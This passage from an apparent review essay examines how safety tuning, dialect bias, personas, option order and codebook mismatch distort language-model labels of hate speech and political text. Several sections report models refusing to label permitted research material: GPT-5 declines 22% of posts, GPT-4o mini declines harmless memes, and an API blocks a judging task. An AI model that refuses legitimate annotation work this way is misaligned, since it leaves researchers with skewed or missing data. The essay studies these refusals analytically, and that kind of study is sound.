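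Neutrality bias could produce this pattern if the strongest models also get the most training to be balanced. Disputed gold labels or a prompt that omits part of the codebook could also produce it, because reading the text more carefully doesn't help a model that applies a different rule from the one behind the gold labels. Macro-F1 falls in all of these cases. To distinguish them, a researcher would count how many posts with a gold label of "favor" or "against" each model labels "none" and how many it puts on the wrong side. No such count seems to have been published yet for any frontier model of 2026.

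## Toxic and hateful text: over-flagging, refusals and filters

When safety-tuned models label hateful text, the worry is usually that they flag too much, not that they hold back as they may with stance labels. A model trained to be careful about race, religion or sexuality may label a harmless post hateful because it mentions one of them. In Kotte's test, for example, Mistral and Qwen labelled more than half of the harmless tweets as hate speech. A model may also refuse to label a post, and the researcher then has to decide how to handle the missing label.

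### Reacting to the group instead of the meaning

In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) give an example of the kind of harmless text that language models of the time mistook for hate speech: the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime without attacking anyone. They tested Llama-2 (7B), Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on three collections of implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility without openly hateful words. They tried five ways of asking, from a yes-or-no question to filling in a blank with "hateful" or "neutral".

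They then compared recall with precision for the "hateful" label. If recall is much higher, the model finds most of the hateful posts only because it flags too many posts. Llama-2 and Mixtral mostly showed this pattern on two of the three collections. On one of these, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. The problem was much weaker on the third collection, whose harmless texts rarely combined a sensitive group with a sensitive topic. One such text mentions Muslims who migrated to the US in the 19th century. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the combination misleads the models. This is plausible, but their evidence is a comparison of whole collections, which also differ in other ways.

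GPT-3.5 erred slightly toward missing hidden hostility rather than over-flagging. OpenAI had trained it for safety, so safety tuning doesn't always make a model oversensitive.

Over-flagging also predates safety-tuned chatbots. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite, tested two research classifiers and two commercial moderation services. Its test sentences included the same word used for different purposes, such as a slur aimed at someone and the same slur used with pride by the people it targets. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recount that these systems got only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of slurs right, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They think the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but very few friendly uses of slurs.

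Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, also tested whether the problem persists. They gave similar pairs of cases in 11 languages to five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are language models trained to screen text for safety. They measured how well each system ranked hateful cases above their harmless look-alikes, and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems fell short of the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The test doesn't cover the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that many social scientists use.

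Asking a model directly whether a post is "hateful" may be part of the problem. *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* (Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2026) compared human ratings with those of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on ten attributes. The models' ratings closely followed the human ones on whether a comment insults or humiliates someone, but ran in the opposite direction on respect, sentiment and hate speech. Since the models could recognise insults, the consistent reversal may mean that they read the rating scale backwards. Predicting each comment's overall hate score from the models' ratings of the separate attributes explained up to 71% of the variation and worked better than asking the models for the score directly. Researchers may therefore get better labels if their codebooks ask about specific attributes, such as whether a post insults someone, and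 not for an overall judgement of hatefulness.

### Moderation systems that disagree

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million invented sentences. The systems were four general language models, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer. Most of the sentences were hateful by design. Each combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and most added a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so any difference in a system's scores between groups came from the group's name.

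Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service to 0.51 for Perspective, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the averages for two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
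| OpenAI moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

A researcher who used OpenAI's service to compare hostility toward these groups would find a difference of 0.40 between identical sets of insults. With Mistral's service the difference would be 0.03.

Raw scores from different systems aren't fully comparable. Fasching and Lelkes calculated that Mistral's service flags a sentence above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so a score of 0.5 means "hateful" on OpenAI's service but "harmless" on Mistral's. The score at which the general models labeled a sentence "hateful" also varied from group to group.

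Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition of hate speech, to see what each model treats as hateful by default. Many definitions cover race and religion but not political views, so the low scores for insults to "woke people" may reflect a narrower definition rather than a failure to notice the insult. A codebook that specifies whether hate speech includes attacks on political views would probably remove some of the disagreement.

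Fasching and Lelkes also wrote friendly sentences about the same groups. When these contained no slurs, most systems gave them an average score below 0.02, so a group's name alone no longer triggers most systems, at least in very simple sentences. Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99. Fasching and Lelkes count this as a false positive, though many people would call praise for the Klan hateful.

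The systems disagreed most about friendly sentences on "alt-right members", which Mistral's service scored 0.96 on average and GPT-4o 0.00. They also differed widely on friendly sentences containing a racial slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ran from 0.86 to 1.00 and those of OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude's high scores could be right, since a stranger who uses the slur insults people even while praising them. But researchers studying reclaimed slurs might define such sentences as not hateful in their codebook. Fasching and Lelkes had no human ratings to settle such cases, but they are now comparing the systems with human perceptions, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

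### African-American English

African-American English has its own consistent grammar, in which "she be working" means that she works regularly. Automated systems flag it more often than standard American English, and did so before anyone used chatbots as annotators. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which classifiers trained on human-labeled hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. The bias came partly from the annotators, who called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect.

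Using language models as annotators has not removed the bias against African-American English. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put tweets in African-American English into categories such as "hate" and "abuse" more often than tweets in standard English. They also wrongly flagged harmless tweets more often when these were in African-American English, which suggests the gap was not only due to what the tweets said. When Okpala and Cheng mentioned the dialect in the prompt, much as the earlier researchers had done with human annotators, the models gave tweets in that dialect negative labels even more often.

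Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote each text in both dialects so that the content did not differ. Between January and March 2026, 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, labelled 20 pairs of messages for toxicity and anger. Eighteen of the models labelled the African-American version toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 labelled it angry more often, by 15 points on average. If two communities posted the same things in different dialects, a study using these labels would report that one was more toxic. Törnberg added the dialect features systematically to constructed messages, so the gap for real posts may be larger or smaller.

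Törnberg also put first names typical of different ethnic groups into otherwise identical biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as more hireable than people with White-associated names, by 3 points on average. But when the only cue was dialect, all 19 rated the speaker of African-American English as less hireable, by 31 points. Törnberg suspects that developers trained away discrimination by name, which auditors look for, and left the less visible dialect bias in place. If so, the safety tuning was too narrow rather than too strong. Törnberg did not test base models, which would show whether the dialect gap existed before tuning.

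Larger models may help somewhat. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that hints about a speaker's ethnicity can flip a hate-speech label, more often for some ethnicities than for others, and that larger models are less affected. But size alone doesn't remove the dialect gap, since GPT-5 was among the models in Törnberg's results that attributed more anger to the African-American versions.

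### When the model gives no label

Some of the models Törnberg tested often returned no usable answer. The three Gemini models answered only 75% to 80% of the requests in the dialect experiment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 70% in the experiment with names. Törnberg attributed the missing answers to refusals and safety filters on questions about negative traits, and excluded them from the analysis. In Fasching and Lelkes's study, Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs. In both studies, the missing answers mainly involved the sensitive material that the researchers most wanted to measure.

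Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, show how much the handling of refusals can matter. They asked GPT-4o mini to analyse the image and text of 500 memes from a public collection step by step before deciding whether each meme was hateful. The model refused 144 of the 487 memes with usable results, giving replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." Selvanayagam and Kurti scored all 144 as "hateful", assuming that the safety filters respond to hateful content.

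The researchers' own examples count against the assumption that refused memes are hateful. GPT-4o mini refused to label a popular meme format showing a laughing Leonardo DiCaprio and a harmless meme about the "evolution" of Indians since independence in 1947. In the published counts, 217 of the 487 memes (44.6%) are labelled hateful, compared with 25.7% in the gold labels. The paper describes these counts as excluding refusals, but they add up to 487, so they appear to include them. Without the refusals, the model labelled 73 of 343 memes hateful (21.3%). It therefore seems to flag far too many memes or slightly too few, depending on whether refusals are counted as hateful, which was the researchers' choice.

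Only 113 of the memes scored as hateful were hateful according to the gold labels. Even if the model refused all 113, the other 31 of its 144 refusals were for harmless memes.

To find out what had triggered the refusals, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent each of the 144 images again without the meme's text. The model refused 72 of them and accepted the other 72. They conclude that the image triggered half of the refusals and the text the other half, through two separate filters that ignore context. The evidence for the claims about the text and the filters is weaker. The model may have refused the 72 memes whose images it later accepted because of the combination of image and text, not the text itself. The apologies in its replies could also come from its training as easily as from an external filter.

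### GPT-5 and the posts it refused

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, tested several models on 1,178 posts that combine text with an image. When asked to sort the posts into types of hate, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, refused 261 (22.2%). GPT-5-mini, the older GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models refused none.

The dataset has separate labels for each post's text, its image and the two together, which makes it possible to see what triggered GPT-5's refusals. It refused 152 hateful posts and 109 harmless ones. Of the harmless ones, 108 had text or an image that looked hateful on its own, for example because the author was quoting a slur to condemn it. GPT-5 refused about two thirds of the harmless posts in which both parts looked hateful, but only one of about 360 in which neither did. The same surface cues lead to over-flagging, so GPT-5 may be refusing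 to label the same posts that other models mislabel.

Sun and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, as researchers commonly do. On the simpler question of whether a post is hateful at all, GPT-5 correctly labeled about 74% of the posts it answered, and GPT-4o about 76% of the whole set, so the two look about equally good. If each refusal counted as a failure, GPT-5's accuracy would drop to 58%.

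### Three prevalence figures from the same labels

The same 261 refusals illustrate how refusals can change a published result. People judged 462 of the 1,178 posts hateful, so the true prevalence is 39.2%. To isolate the effect of the refusals, suppose, contrary to fact, that GPT-5 made no errors on the 917 posts it answered. It would then have found 310 hateful posts among them.

| What the researcher does with the 261 refusals | Calculation | Prevalence of hate |
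|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 310 / 917 | 33.8% |
| Counts them as hateful | (310 + 261) / 1,178 | 48.5% |
| Sends them to human annotators | (310 + 152) / 1,178 | 39.2% |

The first two figures differ by almost 15 percentage points, even though every label is correct. A script that recorded refusals as harmless would give a fourth figure, 26.3%.

Dropping refusals lowers the estimate because GPT-5 refused 32.9% of the hateful posts and only 15.2% of the harmless ones. If p is the true prevalence, r₁ the refusal rate for hateful posts and r₀ the rate for harmless posts, the two shortcuts give:

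prevalence after dropping refusals = p(1 − r₁) / [p(1 − r₁) + (1 − p)(1 − r₀)]

prevalence after counting refusals as hateful = p + (1 − p)r₀

The first formula gives the right answer only when the two refusal rates are equal, however high they are. If a model refused half of all posts at random, the estimate would be unbiased but less precise. The second formula gives the right answer only when the model never refuses a harmless post. A researcher can't check either condition from the model's output, because the refused posts have no labels.

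Having people label the refused posts solves this, but it takes time and exposes them to the posts they might most want to avoid. At the same refusal rate, a collection of a million posts would leave more than 220,000 to label. Labeling a random sample of these would be enough, since the researcher only needs to know what share of the refused posts is hateful.

### Which targets draw the most refusals

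Refusals can also distort comparisons between groups, if models refuse to label posts about some groups more often than others. The most detailed figures come from detoxification, in which a model rewrites a hateful post politely while keeping its meaning. Those refusal rates don't apply to labelling, because a model has more reason to refuse when it has to produce its own version of the message than when it chooses a category.

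Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models this rewriting task on three English datasets. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on model and dataset. They counted a reply as a refusal even if the model did the rewriting but added a lecture. In a labelling study, an added lecture might only make it harder for a script to extract the label.

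Im and colleagues divided each target type's share of the refusals by its share of the dataset. A ratio above 1 means the models refused posts about that type of target disproportionately often.

| Target of the post | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

If posts about nationality made up 10% of a dataset, they would make up about 16% of the refusals. The models also refused the more toxic posts more often, while swear words had less effect. Another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, labelled which replies were refusals and which groups the posts targeted, so some of the differences may reflect its errors.

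If labelling follows the same pattern, a study that drops refusals would lose more of the hatred aimed at foreigners than of that aimed at women, making xenophobia look rarer by comparison. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent ratios for labelling, but researchers could easily calculate them from past refusals if they kept them.

### Websites, APIs and filters

Researchers often test a prompt on a chatbot's website and then label the full collection through the API, but the two may behave differently. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in October 2025, once through each company's website and once through its API. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of the researchers then judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more filtered or cautious.

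| Model and judge | Website more moderated | API more moderated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, human judges | 6% | 4% |
| Gemini, GPT-4o as judge | 18% | 9% |
| Gemini, Claude as judge | 42% | 6% |
| GPT-5, human judges | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-5, GPT-4o as judge | 18% | 13% |
| GPT-5, Claude as judge | 78% | 5% |

Every judge found the websites stricter, but the judges disagreed widely about how much stricter. The human judges saw a difference in either direction in only 10 of the 100 Gemini pairs and 4 of the GPT-5 pairs, too few to rule out chance. Each statement also got only one reply per interface, at settings that allow random variation, so even two replies from the same API would differ somewhat. Lipphardt and colleagues did not measure that variation.

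The difference also depended on the subject. GPT-4o judged Gemini's website stricter on sexuality and politics, but not on hate speech. The study compared conversational replies, so it doesn't show how often labels would differ. It does give researchers a reason to test a prompt through the interface they will use for the full collection.

Using the API doesn't remove the filters. Lipphardt and colleagues planned to use Gemini as another judge, a labelling task in which the model picks the more moderated of two replies, but the API blocked every attempt on safety grounds. From outside, researchers usually can't tell whether the model's training or a separate filter has stopped a request. The same uncertainty affects comparisons of accuracy, so Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, attribute the differences they found to censorship in models as deployed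 rather than to safety alignment in isolation.

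## The case that safety tuning is not the main cause and may help

A model can mislabel a post for reasons unrelated to safety. It may react to the name of a political party, favor whichever option comes first in a list, or define "toxic" more broadly than the codebook does. One view is that causes like these explain most of the errors, and that researchers who blame safety tuning may overlook problems they could fix themselves.

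The rival view also holds that safety tuning may improve the labels for harmful text. To decline hateful requests reliably, a model must recognise which ones are hateful, including those without slurs. The examples that teach it to decline therefore also train it to recognise hate, as an annotator must. Removing this training would not produce a neutral annotator, because the model would still have the prejudices of its pre-training text.

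### Aligned models compared with "uncensored" ones

Selvaganapathy and Nasim compared how well aligned models and "uncensored" models, which have minimal safety training, label explicit and implicit hate speech. The aligned models scored 69.0% on the study's strict measure of accuracy, and the uncensored ones scored 64.1%. The uncensored models should have scored higher if guardrails mainly got in the way of labelling hate speech. Assigning the models political personas also swayed the uncensored ones more.

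The size of this advantage is uncertain. In their 2025 preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim reported 78.7% for the aligned models and 64.1% for the uncensored ones. In the final version, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, the uncensored figure was the same, but the gap fell from 14.6 points to 4.9. Neither abstract gives a reason. New test posts would probably have changed both figures, so the revision more likely affected only the aligned models, perhaps through a different selection of models or a stricter rule for refusals. Refusals made that much difference to GPT-5's accuracy in the study by Sun and colleagues.

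Selvaganapathy and Nasim also softened their conclusion. In the preprint, they described safety alignment as "a strong ideological anchor" that makes models resist personas. In the final version, they say only that higher accuracy and resistance go together, and they prefer the term "censorship-as-deployed" for what separates the two groups. The study compares models as deployed, so an aligned model and an uncensored one may differ in size, base model, training data and system prompt as well as in safety tuning. People often make uncensored models by retraining a released model until it stops refusing, which can damage its other abilities. The 5-point gap is useful to a researcher choosing between such models, but it doesn't show how much safety tuning itself contributed.

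All the models in the study, including the uncensored ones, had serious trouble with irony, so a model doesn't need heavy safety tuning to make that kind of error.

Resistance to personas protects the labels from a stray political phrase in the prompt. But a model that resists personas may also be slow to adopt a codebook that differs from its default definition of hate speech.

Some evidence suggests that training focused on safety helps a model look past surface cues. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues separated hatefulness from swearing and found that language models did worse on hateful posts without swear words and on harmless posts with them. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically to screen text for safety, was more robust. However, a screening model differs from a chatbot that has learned to refuse, and GPT-5's refusals closely followed surface cues.

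### A party's name in the text

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated with language models an experiment that the political scientists Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run on ten human coders. The experiment used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, each in five versions, one with no party name and four that named a party, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models each labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral about immigration, and did so ten times.

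The table shows how naming a party changed the probability of each label, in percentage points, compared with the version that named no party. The neutral figure for the Freedom Party follows from the other two.

| Party in the statement | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

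The rest of the statement was identical, so a study using these labels would exaggerate the differences between what the parties wrote. Training to sound balanced doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should have made neutral labels more common whichever party the statement named. Neutral labels instead became slightly rarer.

The human coders had reacted only to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party. The models also reacted to the Social Democrats and the centre-right People's Party, and they reacted more strongly than the human coders. In the analysis closest to the one for human coders, naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by 46 percentage points for the models and 22 for the human coders. The smaller figures in the table come from a more conservative analysis that doesn't adjust for differences between the statements.

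The party's name also affected how well the models matched the human coders. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.68 on statements that named the Social Democrats and 0.37 on those that named the Freedom Party. A researcher who checked the labels only on mainstream parties would overestimate their quality.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers suspect that the models learned these associations in pre-training because, for example, far-right parties often appear in text about discrimination. They acknowledge that they can't confirm this, and they tested no base models.

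Letting the party's name affect the label is sometimes reasonable. "A modern and objective immigration policy" probably means different things to the Greens and the Freedom Party, and a researcher studying what parties intend may want the label to reflect that. If the study is about whether the parties' language has converged, the researcher should remove the names before labelling.

### Personas in the prompt

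Researchers often give the model a role, as Rogers and Zhang did when they asked GPT-3.5 to act as a "narratologist". Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested how much a role with political views can shift labels. They had each model answer a political questionnaire in the role of each of 200,000 computer-generated personas (descriptions of people). For each model, they then selected 400 personas with extreme answers and had the model label the same set of posts in each of those roles.

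Adding a persona barely changed overall accuracy. On a general hate-speech collection, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 78.0% without a persona and averaged 78.3% with one. The researchers also tested the model on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all hateful according to the gold labels. The table shows the share of these posts that the model labelled hateful.

| Target of the attack | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
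|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

With right-wing personas, the model missed almost six in ten attacks on left-wingers, although its weights and safety tuning were the same throughout. By contrast, left-wing personas made the 8-billion-parameter Llama flag more attacks on every group, so it became stricter overall rather than only toward attacks on one side.

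Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme personas, and an ordinary role in a prompt probably has a smaller effect. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Navigating the digital spectrum*, 2026) tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and found that personas had a modest effect on hate-speech labels compared with the effects of model size and the group under attack. For sentiment, agreement was highest when the prompt gave no persona or a centrist one.

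The choice of model can also matter a great deal. In *SubData* (2024), Llama detected 49% of the hate speech, Mistral 36% and Qwen 20%, averaged over left-wing and right-wing personas. All three models detected more with left-wing personas than with right-wing ones. Safety tuning may be one reason for the gap between the models, but they also differ in many other ways.

Civelli and colleagues say that researchers still need to test models with extensive safety tuning. Selvaganapathy and Nasim's results suggest that personas would sway such models less, in which case safety tuning would protect against this source of error.

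### The order of the options

Biomedical abstracts contain little that safety tuning would teach a model to avoid, which makes them useful for studying other causes of error. In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) had three sizes of Llama 3.1 sort 816 abstracts by their main contribution: an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then applied three checks from survey research, where people are known to favour certain positions in a list. Li changed which letter went with each option, changed the order of the lettered options, and asked what the main contribution was *not*.

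Depending on the check, between 10.5% and 25.4% of the smallest model's labels changed. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, still changed more than 5% of its labels on average. The rarest category, "interesting hypothesis", was generally the least stable. The reversed question is harder to follow than the original, which may explain some of the changes it produced. But changing only the letters or the order should not affect the labels.

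The unstable labels also affected conclusions. Li used them to test whether technical advances receive fewer citations than new findings, and reran the analysis after each change to the prompt. In 5 of the 15 reruns, the estimate gained or lost statistical significance at the lenient 10% level.

In a stance study, a model's preference for options at a certain place in the list could look like neutrality bias. If the prompt always lists "neutral" last and the model tends to choose the last option, the results will contain too many neutral labels. A researcher can check for this by having the model label a sample of posts with the options in several orders.

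### The model's definition and the codebook's

The message "you are awful at this" might count as toxic in a study of online gaming because it insults another player, but it wouldn't count as hate speech under a definition that requires an attack on a protected group. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) uses this example to explain why a model can misapply a codebook even when it interprets the text correctly. The model has already learned a concept of toxicity in training, which may differ from the researcher's.

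*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested whether models label toxic content more accurately when their own definitions of toxicity are closer to the official ones. Nine models answered questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" Other software then scored how close each answer was in meaning to the official definitions of six toxicity datasets, giving 54 combinations of model and dataset. Models with closer definitions tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between the datasets. Squaring that correlation, as is usual, suggests that the match in definitions accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. That is a substantial share for a single cause, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

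The researchers also tested whether the models did well simply because they had memorised the test posts. They gave each model the beginning of a post and compared its continuation with the real one. None of their three measures of memorisation had a positive relationship with accuracy.

Adding the codebook's definition to the prompt often doesn't correct a model's labeling errors. Casanova and colleagues started with prompts that gave only the name of the task, then added definitions, examples or automatically selected examples. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the models' original errors, and the models were especially unlikely to correct answers they had given with high confidence. Changing the prompt can also make correct labels wrong, so a researcher has to count both corrections and new errors.

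The models responded to changes in the definition. When Casanova and colleagues substituted a narrower definition from another dataset, the models labelled fewer posts toxic, and with a broader definition they labelled more. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same even when the definition was wrong for the task, so a high confidence score doesn't show that a model is using the right definition.

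*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined sentences that differ only in the identity term and found that models can define hate speech differently for different groups, which high overall accuracy hides. If a model applies a stricter standard to insults against one religion than to insults against another, researchers can't use its labels to fairly compare hostility toward the two.

However, definition mismatch isn't entirely separate from safety tuning. Casanova and colleagues trace what a model treats as toxic to both pre-training and later tuning, and all nine of their models had undergone both. A model might well learn a very broad definition of harm from refusal examples, then apply it to posts that the codebook counts as harmless. The mismatch would then be one way safety tuning distorts labels, not an alternative explanation.

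### When the gold label is in doubt

Some of what researchers count as model error is disagreement about whether the gold label is right. In *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, Yang (2024) trained a classifier on 135,556 social media comments labelled by crowd-workers. It matched their labels on 94% of the test comments. Yang then reread a random sample of the comments where they differed and sided with the classifier 70% of the time. If that rate held for all the disagreements, the classifier would be wrong on about 2% of the comments and the crowd-workers on about 4%, not counting any that both got wrong. Yang's reading is also a human judgement, and someone else might have sided with the crowd-workers more often.

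Judgements of hate speech also depend on who makes them. For *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), annotators reported their type on the Myers–Briggs test, a popular personality test with weak scientific support. "Feeling" types labelled more posts hateful than "thinking" types did. The researchers then assigned these types to four open models as personas. The models were more confident that posts were hateful when given "thinking" personas, the opposite of the human pattern. They also exaggerated some personality differences. So a researcher can't count on personas to reproduce the disagreements among human annotators.

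If human disagreement is random, it lowers every model's measured accuracy without making any category look too common. Human labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction, as in the Austrian experiment, where coders gave more favourable ratings to statements that named the Greens. If researchers used those labels as the gold standard, a model with the same bias could score higher than one that ignored party names.

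### Missed slurs and the wrong base model

Yang's study also shows how easily researchers can blame alignment without good evidence. The classifier did better than the crowd-workers on long comments but missed some short, obviously hateful ones that combined a racial slur with swear words. Yang concluded that human efforts to make models safe had greatly limited the classifier's performance.

The classifier relied on NV-Embed-v2, a model that converts each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Yang identified Mistral 7B as the base model of NV-Embed-v2 and asked Mistral 7B for the most offensive slur against Black people. It replied with "N-word" instead of the slur. Yang took this as evidence that the base model censors itself and that NV-Embed-v2 has the same problem because it was built on that model.

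But Yang asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning, so its answer doesn't show how the base model would have replied. The model also gave the standard euphemism for the slur, which suggests that it recognised the word. Its refusal to write the slur doesn't show that it would miss it in a comment.

Yang mentions another possible cause but doesn't test it. The first of NV-Embed-v2's two training phases used search data with very little toxic text, which may have made the model worse at representing slurs. The simple statistical model that turned the numbers into labels could also have caused some of the errors. A fairer test would be to build the same classifier on both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and compare how many slurs each one missed. Yang also suggests, without testing it, that models without self-censorship could detect hate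 speech almost perfectly.

### Errors that run in the same direction

Party names, personas and the order of options help explain why a model's labels change when the text or prompt changes, but it is less clear that they explain why several models make the same kind of mistake. The models that labelled the Weibo posts all leaned toward neutral, the models in Kotte's study all found too few tweets opposing abortion, and nearly all the models in Törnberg's study rated messages in African-American English as more toxic. If the models were guessing, or the human annotators had disagreed at random, some models should have erred in the other direction.

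Shared causes other than safety tuning could explain part of this, such as how the Weibo and abortion prompts defined their categories, or a bias against African-American English that older classifiers already had.

These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies tested them against safety tuning. Most of these models had been trained to avoid harm or had learned from other models with that training, so they also have safety tuning in common. Safety tuning could have added to an existing bias, and older systems' high error rate doesn't show how much of the current error it causes.

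Refusals are harder to explain on the rival view. A vague codebook might lead a model to choose the wrong category, but it wouldn't normally lead it to refuse to choose one. GPT-5 refused to label many of the posts in the study by Sun and colleagues, probably because of safety training and filters.

The studies of party names, option order and definitions show that these causes matter, but not that they matter more than safety tuning. A researcher can delete a party's name or reorder the options and rerun the model, but none of these studies also ran the model without its safety tuning, so they can't show how many of the errors would have remained.

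## The same model before and after alignment

Most of the models compared so far, including the aligned and "uncensored" ones, differ in much more than safety tuning, so either view can explain most of the results. A better test is to compare a base model with its own aligned version. The two share their pre-training, so any difference between them must come from the later training, which includes training to follow instructions as well as safety tuning.

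Few researchers have compared how the same model labels text before and after alignment. The two most detailed studies for social scientists instead examined text that models wrote about politics and social groups.

### Partisan signals inside Llama 3.1

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the aligned version, which Meta calls Instruct. The model processes text in 32 layers, and its internal state after each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam used a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from these numbers whether a text sounds Republican or Democratic.

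The probe came from earlier research on the Instruct version, which used 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress. The researchers recorded the model's internal state for each tweet and found the weights that best separated the two parties. The partisan score of any text is then a weighted sum:

score = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆

where h is the internal state and w the weights. A positive score means Republican-sounding and a negative one Democratic-sounding. Together, the weights define a direction in the model's internal state, and the score measures how far a text lies along it. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 93.5% of the time.

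Tam gave both versions 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is", and calculated the score for each.

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range shrank more than fourfold, and the standard deviation shrank a little more than threefold. The standard deviation is the safer figure because the range depends on only the two most extreme prompts.

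The text changed as well. The base version took sides, though not always the same side. It continued the abortion prompt with "a right, not a privilege" and wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct version called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and began listing arguments.

Tam argues that alignment left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the text the model writes. The probe could separate the parties using the Instruct version's own internal state, which is the best evidence for the first claim. To test the second, Tam pushed the internal state of both versions along narrower directions while they were writing, including one associated with attacks on Joe Biden. With that push, the base version called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct version still described them in balanced terms.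 However, the earlier research had made the Instruct version write partisan text by pushing it along the full partisan direction, so alignment may have weakened the connection without cutting it.

The study's main limit is that the probe was trained on the Instruct version. The same direction may track something other than party in the base version, and Tam warns against reading the base scores as partisan. Settling this would take a second probe trained on the base version. The score also picks up style. Almost all the Instruct scores were on the Republican side, although the text was balanced, and Tam traced part of this to a formal, list-like style that was more common in Republican tweets. If the Instruct version approaches most questions in that style, its scores would be more alike even if its politics had not changed.

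Tam measured generated text and internal states, not labels, so any conclusion about annotation is an inference. The probe's accuracy is encouraging because it shows that an aligned model's internal states still encode the partisan cues in a tweet. It is still unknown whether those cues affect the label the model assigns.

A researcher could test whether the Instruct version holds back on political labels by asking it to label the congressional tweets by party and comparing its answers with the probe's. The probe has an advantage because it learned from labelled examples, so the researcher would need to run the same comparison on a harmless topic, such as sport. A larger gap for politics than for sport would suggest that the model is holding back.

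### Simulated survey respondents

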